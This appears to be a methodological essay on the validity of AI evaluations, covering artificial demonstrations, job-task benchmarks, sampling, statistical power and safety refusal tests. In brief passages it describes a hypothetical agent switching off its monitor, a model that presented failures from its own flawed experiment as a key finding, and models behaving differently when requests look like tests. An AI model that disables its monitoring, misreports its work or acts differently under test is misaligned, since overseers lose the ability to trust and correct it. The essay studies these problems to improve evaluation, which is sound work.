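Some experiments aren't meant to predict what happens under typical conditions. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended them in his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He argued that researchers may instead be testing a theory's prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen even if it rarely does. Critics often dismiss a laboratory study because its volunteers are unusual or its setting is artificial. Mook said this objection assumes the researchers want to predict everyday behaviour, which they often don't.

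One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with baby monkeys, which clung to a cloth model of a mother rather than a wire one that gave milk. Wild monkeys never meet either model, but the result still counts against the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them, because that theory predicted the opposite. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, had already argued that theoretical research shouldn't try to maximise external validity in any single study.

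Mook's argument justifies many demonstrations in AI safety. Suppose researchers put an agent in a contrived office where it can switch off the program that monitors it, and it does so in 3 of 100 runs. No real office looks like this, but the result still disproves the claim that the model never switches off its monitoring program. A company that relied on that claim when deciding to release the model needs another safeguard.

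| Claim from the demonstration | Does Mook's argument protect it? |
|---|---|
| The model can switch off its monitor | Yes |
| A theory that predicts it never will is wrong | Yes |
| The model does so in 3% of its work | No |
| An update that halves the rate in this office halves it everywhere | No |
| This model is more dangerous than one that did it once in 100 runs | No |

The last three claims are about how often or how much. To estimate how often an agent will switch off its monitor in real work, a researcher needs to know how often real tasks offer the opportunity and how often the agent takes it there. If one task in 10,000 offers it and the 3% carries over, the agent will switch off its monitor in 3 of every million tasks. If every task offers it, the agent will do so in 30,000 of every million. The demonstration gives no information about how often real tasks offer the opportunity,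 and only a rough guess at how often the agent would take it.

A failed demonstration is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If the agent never switches off the monitor in 100 runs, the true rate in that office could still be as high as about 3%, and other offices remain untested. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made the same point about misuse studies, which can cover only a few ways of causing harm. Finding that AI gives no help with one of them doesn't rule out that it helps with others.

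Mook also observed that artificial conditions can strengthen a general claim. If a safeguard withstands testers who know exactly how it works, it will probably withstand attackers who don't. This inference depends on the test being harder than real use in every way that matters, but testers with a week may miss weaknesses that thousands of users find in a year.

The defence answers only the objection that an experiment is untypical. If a bug in the harness switched off the monitor, or the agent mistook the office for a game, the demonstration would not show what the researchers think it shows.

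### Benchmarks and real work

People who buy AI systems usually want to predict how the systems will perform in ordinary work, so they can't rely on Mook's argument. Several recent benchmarks therefore use tasks from real jobs. For GDPval, OpenAI took about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare models' work with that of human professionals. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the leading models were approaching parity.

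The Remote Labor Index, released at about the same time, gave a very different impression. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators count a project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent at the benchmark's release automated 2.5% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals on paid work, so much of the gap probably comes from which tasks they include. Either result alone would have given a poor idea of what AI could do at work.

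Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to come with greater practical usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

Epoch AI, a research group studying trends in AI, has tried to get closer to a whole job by testing models on its own work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a first attempt, in which a researcher gave agents three tasks, mostly from the researcher's own job, chosen because they should be hard for AI. The agents failed all three. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the group tried six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

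In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Kelly Hong, Greg Burnham and Lynette Bye report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

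A model can score 65% without producing any acceptable work, because a user needs all of a task's requirements met at once. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it meets all ten about 60% of the time. Modest gains in a benchmark score may therefore make little difference to users for years and then a large difference within months.

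*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason for Epoch to grade by hand rather than with a model judge.

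The index was therefore a poor guide for Epoch in choosing between the two models. Other employers can conclude less, because the test has few tasks, all from one organisation that does research and writing. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If the average score is 65% on the 11 remaining tasks and would have been 100% on the removed one, the average over all 12 is 68%. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but makes its score understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

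### Why results about AI age quickly

Campbell and Stanley treated the date of an experiment as a condition that might interact with the treatment. Ideally, researchers would repeat the experiment on a random sample of past and future dates, but this is impossible. Campbell and Stanley therefore assumed that a result changes over time only because particular conditions have changed. With AI, several important conditions change within months.

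The model is the first test condition to change. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the increase doesn't measure the improvement in models alone. Whatever the cause, the 2.5% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do now. Findings that AI can't do something therefore go out of date fastest, while a demonstration that a particular model can do something remains true of that model.

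Users also change. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that repeating a study with the same people six months later might give a different result because they would be more familiar with language models. A company deciding whether to release a model may therefore need to know how well people will use it in a few years, which a study of today's users doesn't measure.

Reweighting today's results can give a rough idea of the later effect. Suppose AI adds 5 points to the success rate of unskilled users and 25 points to that of skilled users. If 20% of people are skilled today, the average effect is 9 points. If 80% are skilled in three years, it will be 21 points. This assumes that the people who become skilled later will gain as much as those who are skilled already. The later estimate would be too high if today's skilled users are unusually keen, or too low if people discover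 better methods in the meantime.

The alternatives to a model improve too, so a study's result depends on what its control group can use. Suppose each new model raises people's success rate by 3 percentage points over its predecessor. After five releases, the rate has risen from 20% to 35%, but each study comparing a new model with its predecessor has found a gain of only 3 points. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. Safety researchers can avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI.

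A benchmark is easy to rerun on a new model, but a human uplift study needs new participants each time, so its results are often about models that people have stopped using. For example, METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced programmers is about tools from early 2025.

### Sampling tasks, people and models

Experimenters often choose participants carefully but use whatever tasks are convenient. A claim about "coding" or "office work" generalises over tasks as much as over people, and the same sampling logic applies to both. The most straightforward method is to list the tasks people actually do, draw some at random, and include extra examples of the rare but important ones. The results are then reweighted so that each type of task counts in proportion to how often people do it.

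Benchmark designers still have to choose which tasks to include. OpenAI drew GDPval's tasks from nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis considers this approach a mistake. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's impact is very uneven and that a test of the best models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. The paper's benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, and intentionally leaves out government and real estate.

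The two benchmarks measure different things, and a property company would learn more from tasks in its own field than from either overall score. Kan and colleagues' approach has the particular weakness of relying on a forecast of where AI will be useful. If AI turned out to be very useful in real estate, GDPx could not show it.

Human uplift studies have trouble recruiting representative participants. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants, and most recruited whoever was easy to reach through partner organisations or social media. One researcher studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives. A study with an unrepresentative sample can still be informative if the researchers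 explain which differences from the target population probably matter and whether they would raise or lower the result.

Page's study of teachers' comments shows how good sampling can help establish that a result holds widely. Page selected the teachers and classes at random, and the comments improved results in 12 school systems, in six grades and among pupils of every performance level, with almost no sign that the effect varied across these groups. A software company could do something similar with a new AI feature. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release products in stages, so researchers could compare customers who already have the feature with those still waiting for it. The comparison is fair only if the order of release is unrelated to customers' characteristics, which a random order would ensure.

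A claim about a training method, rather than one trained model, needs to be tested on several models. Suppose a developer applies the same safety update to five models, and their refusal rates change by 12, 9, 3, 14 and −2 points. The average change is about 7 points, and the 95% interval for the average effect over many similar models runs from −1 to 15. The interval for the effect on one new model is wider, from about −13 to 27 points, because the effect varies so much between models. A company that plans to apply the update to its own model needs the wider interval. Even the wider interval may be too narrow if the five models come from one developer, since models with similar training data tend to respond alike.

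### Stating the limits of a claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that every study state the population, task, organisational setting and AI system to which its findings apply, and what further evidence would extend them. It advises readers to treat a single study as information about one configuration, not about AI in general.

For the refusal test, such a statement might be: "In June, the update raised refusals of harmful English requests by 22 points when they looked like test items and by 2 points when they looked like ordinary messages. Nobody has tested it in other languages or in long conversations." This is less impressive than a 12-point improvement in safety, but a buyer who knows what its users send can work out what the update would do for those users.

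## Designing one evaluation against all the threats

A developer has to plan most safeguards before the first test, because it can't rerun a model it has deleted or hide requests its engineers have already studied. Here is how it could run the refusal test again from the start, with the threats each choice addresses in brackets.

1. The developer writes down its question: by how many points does the update raise refusals of the harmful English requests that people send in single messages? It also chooses the analysis and the smallest rise worth having, here 5 points. (Picking the best of several results)
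2. It adds harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a parent's question about poison control, to see whether the model refuses more of everything. (A wrong name for the effect)
3. It saves the old and updated models with their instructions, filters and settings. The old model serves as a frozen control, and both answer every request in the same weeks. (History, selection)
4. It draws requests at random from a large pool without looking at any model's answers, and labels each by type so that it can reweight the results to match real use. (Regression to the mean, unrepresentative sample)
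5. It locks away a random half of the requests until the update is finished. (Training contamination, interaction of testing and treatment)
6. Someone outside the update team writes a second version of each request that looks like an ordinary user's message. (Reactive arrangements)
7. Every request starts a new conversation with no stored memory. An agent would also get a new virtual machine. (Maturation, multiple-treatment interference, spillover)
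8. The harness sends both models' requests in a single random order over several days. (History)
9. The developer repeats a run if its own server fails, and counts an answer that hits the length limit as an answer, not as missing. (Dropout)
10. One fixed version of the judge grades all the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, and people check a sample. (Instrumentation)

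Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used several of these safeguards to test whether further training made two small open models less safe. The study also included a *null test*, in which every version of a model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers was noise. For harmful requests, none of the 40 null tests gave a false alarm.

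Kaplan also reran the unmodified model in every session. Its scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so Kaplan did not treat differences of that size as real changes when comparing models across servers. A preliminary run showed an 18-point drop on questions about a model's self-interest. Kaplan then wrote new questions, and the drop shrank to 12 points, which regression to the mean may partly explain.

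### How many requests?

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the two models answer separate sets of requests, each model needs about

n = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

requests. Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the refusal rates, z<sub>1</sub> is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z<sub>2</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power. Telling 62% from 74% takes about 234 independent requests per model.

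*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the 0.5% level for new causal claims, which raises z<sub>1</sub> to 2.81 and the number of requests per model to about 396. The guidelines cover trials with people, but their reasoning also applies to tests of models, because researchers can analyse the data in many ways and early false findings set bad precedents. But a stricter level misses more real effects. With 234 requests per model, a true difference between 62% and 74% would reach the 0.5% level only about half the time. If the developer wants to know whether an update has made a model more dangerous, missing a real change may be worse than a false alarm.

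The redesigned test gives both models the same requests, which usually reduces the number needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case. It subtracts

2ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

from the part in square brackets, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. If ρ is 0.5, about 118 shared requests are enough at the 5% level. In 40 comparisons of small open models, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

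Pairing helps because it removes differences in difficulty between requests. With a correlation of 0.5, about 175 of 1,000 requests would change from answered to refused after the update, and 55 would change the other way. Only these 230 requests help determine which model refuses more. The fewer the disagreements, the smaller the difference a test can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, treats one gain of 3.0 points as more informative than another of 3.5 because the systems behind the smaller gain disagreed on far fewer questions.

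The developer shouldn't plan for a 12-point effect just because the first test found one, since that result may be inflated. Planning for a 5-point effect takes many more requests:

| | 5% level | 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| **62% and 74%, separate requests** | 234 per model | 396 per model |
| **62% and 74%, shared requests** | 118 | 199 |
| **69% and 74%, separate requests** | 1,276 per model | 2,164 per model |
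| **69% and 74%, shared requests** | 639 | 1,084 |

The rows for shared requests assume a correlation of 0.5, which the developer can check in a pilot. All the figures assume that the requests are independent. For one pair of models on a leaderboard, Kotawala calculates that 432 questions would be enough if they were independent, but about 13,600 are needed after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

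Real safety tests can be far too small. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. One model's refusal rate fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct medical advice, a drop the test could not distinguish from noise. When a test finds no change, the developer should therefore report how large a change the test could have missed.

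Sampling several answers to each request also helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question in its sample-size formula, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller. Extra answers don't replace a larger set of requests, though.

### Reading the combined result

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 requests from the first test and 1,100 locked ones, each in both wordings. The update raises refusals by these amounts:

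| | Original wording | Ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests from the first test** | 12 points | 9 points |
| **Locked requests** | 8 points | 5 points |

The main result is the 5-point effect at the bottom right, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8 if the correlation is 0.5. The effect is 4 points larger on the old requests than on the locked ones (interval about 0 to 8), which suggests that the update was partly fitted to the test. The 3-point difference between the wordings could easily be chance. The developer can report that the update works on new requests, but would need a larger test to find out how much of the original 12 points came from each threat.

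### Where safeguards conflict

A pinned model makes an effect easier to interpret because the model and its settings stay the same between runs. But people use the live product, whose settings and filters can change. In Kaplan, a reasoning model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful did about as well on the self-interest questions as a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. Some businesses turn reasoning off to save money, so a test that uses only the default setting would miss a change that affects their users. The developer can measure the update's effect on pinned models in each setting that customers use, then repeat a small part of the test on the live service.

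Keeping test items secret makes an evaluation harder for outsiders to check. Secrecy keeps items out of training data and, in subjects such as biological weapons, keeps dangerous details from people who might misuse them. But openness lets others find mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors.

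*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a compromise in which the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent third party and includes a statement from that party in its public report. A neutral organisation can also run the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that withholds its test data from models before the test. With either arrangement, the public has to trust one organisation's checks. The developer could also publish a random tenth of its requests after the test, since that is few enough to replace.

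Tight control can make a study unrealistic. A researcher who studies cyberattacks told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" But without enough control, a realistic study in which participants share answers may not show whether AI made any difference. The guidelines, for example, recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled, so that a better layout can't explain the result. This is the right comparison for a researcher who wants to isolate the model's contribution, but an employer deciding whether to buy the product should compare it with the tools staff already use, because the layout is part of what the employer would be paying for.

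Short studies leave little time for the model to be updated or for participants to drop out or share answers. Long ones can show whether people get better at using AI, lose skills they no longer practise, or lose interest once the novelty fades. But Paskov and colleagues warn that a rigorous study of long tasks may take months or years, during which both the model and the question may change. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to several weeks of practice with AI before a short, supervised test. This would measure some of the learning without a long trial, though it would miss skills that take longer to develop.

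### Guidance for researchers

Published guidance offers limited help with the refusal test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover refusal tests or how to interpret results.

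Researchers who run human uplift studies have more to draw on. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025 and identified nine challenges. They rated each by how specific it is to language models:

| Rating | Challenges |
|---|---|
| **New with language models** | The model changes during the study |
| **Familiar, but the usual remedies are inadequate** | Choosing what the control group may use; differences in AI skill; spillover and unauthorised AI use; participants' expectations |
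| **Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work** | Measuring realistic tasks; recruiting suitable people; documenting the study; applying results to other models and times |

Only one of the nine has little precedent in earlier trials, which supports using the older list of threats as a starting point. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, though, and their sample was narrow. Of the 53 experts they approached, 16 took part, and only one of those worked at an AI company. They conclude that policy should be based on several studies with different designs, because strengthening one kind of validity often weakens another.

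*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is more prescriptive. It turns its five principles (the four kinds of validity, plus transparency) into 33 guidelines, each with practical steps, a reason and the stage of research it applies to. The guidelines include choosing one main outcome in advance, recording harms such as lost skills, and reporting exact p-values with effect sizes instead of just calling a result significant. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

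They would also require much larger samples. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the 0.5% significance level with 80% power, two equal groups would then need about 330 to 590 people in total, but the median study that the interviewees discussed had 110.

### The case for description

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that uplift studies shouldn't be built around hypothesis tests. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. All ten had internet access, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all three days of work on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT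 and three without it.

These numbers are far too small to show an effect. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about half the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the second attempts harder to interpret.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They add that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They recommend instead recording where people make mistakes and how AI changes what they do. In early trials, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could process video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate alone would not have revealed this problem, and knowing about it suggests where a safeguard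 might work.

The argument is persuasive for a study of ten people, but it doesn't justify giving up estimates in larger studies. Differences between people are a reason to randomise and to recruit more participants. Companies also use uplift studies when deciding whether to release a model, and for that they need to know how much the model helps people as well as how it helps them. The two approaches are compatible, and the guidelines recommend interviews, screen recordings and chat logs alongside the numbers.

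Romero-Severson and colleagues still favour large studies. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the AI group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But at that rate, 100 people would have only a 63% chance of producing even one success. A 95% chance would take about 300 people, plus a control group.

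### Threats, signs and safeguards

The table follows the order of the 1963 list and adds the two forms of interference that it lacks.

| Threat | Telltale sign | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History** | The frozen control's score also changes | Run both models in the same weeks, in random order | An event may affect the two models differently |
| **Maturation** | People without AI also improve | Use a randomised control group | Skills with AI that take longer than the study to develop |
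| **Testing** | The control group does better on its second test | Leave out the first test, or give it to both groups | A first test may change how well the treatment works |
| **Instrumentation** | Saved answers get different scores when graded again | Have one fixed judge grade old and new answers blind | The judge may misread one model's style |
| **Regression to the mean** | Items chosen for low scores improve without treatment | Choose items before seeing scores, or retest the old model on them | A retest of the chosen items misses losses on the others |
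| **Selection** | The groups differ before the treatment | Assign people at random; give models the same requests | Small groups may still differ by chance |
| **Dropout** | One group has more missing results | Set rules for failed runs in advance; analyse people by original assignment | The missing people's results remain unknown |
| **Selection–maturation interaction** | The groups were already improving at different rates | Assign people at random | Later dropout can make the groups unequal again |
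| **Interaction of testing and treatment** | The update has a larger effect on old requests than on unseen ones | Lock away a random set of requests | The locked requests work only once |
| **Interaction of selection and treatment** | The effect differs between kinds of people or requests | Sample from real use and reweight | Reweighting can't cover groups that the test left out |
| **Reactive arrangements** | The effect shrinks when requests look ordinary | Test an ordinary-looking version of each request | The model may recognise that version as a test too |
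| **Multiple-treatment interference** | Results depend on the order of tasks or treatments | Start each run afresh; vary the order for people | An agent may work differently after weeks of keeping notes |
| **Spillover and unauthorised AI use** | Logs show shared answers or AI use in the control group | Separate the groups and monitor AI use | Participants may hide what they did |
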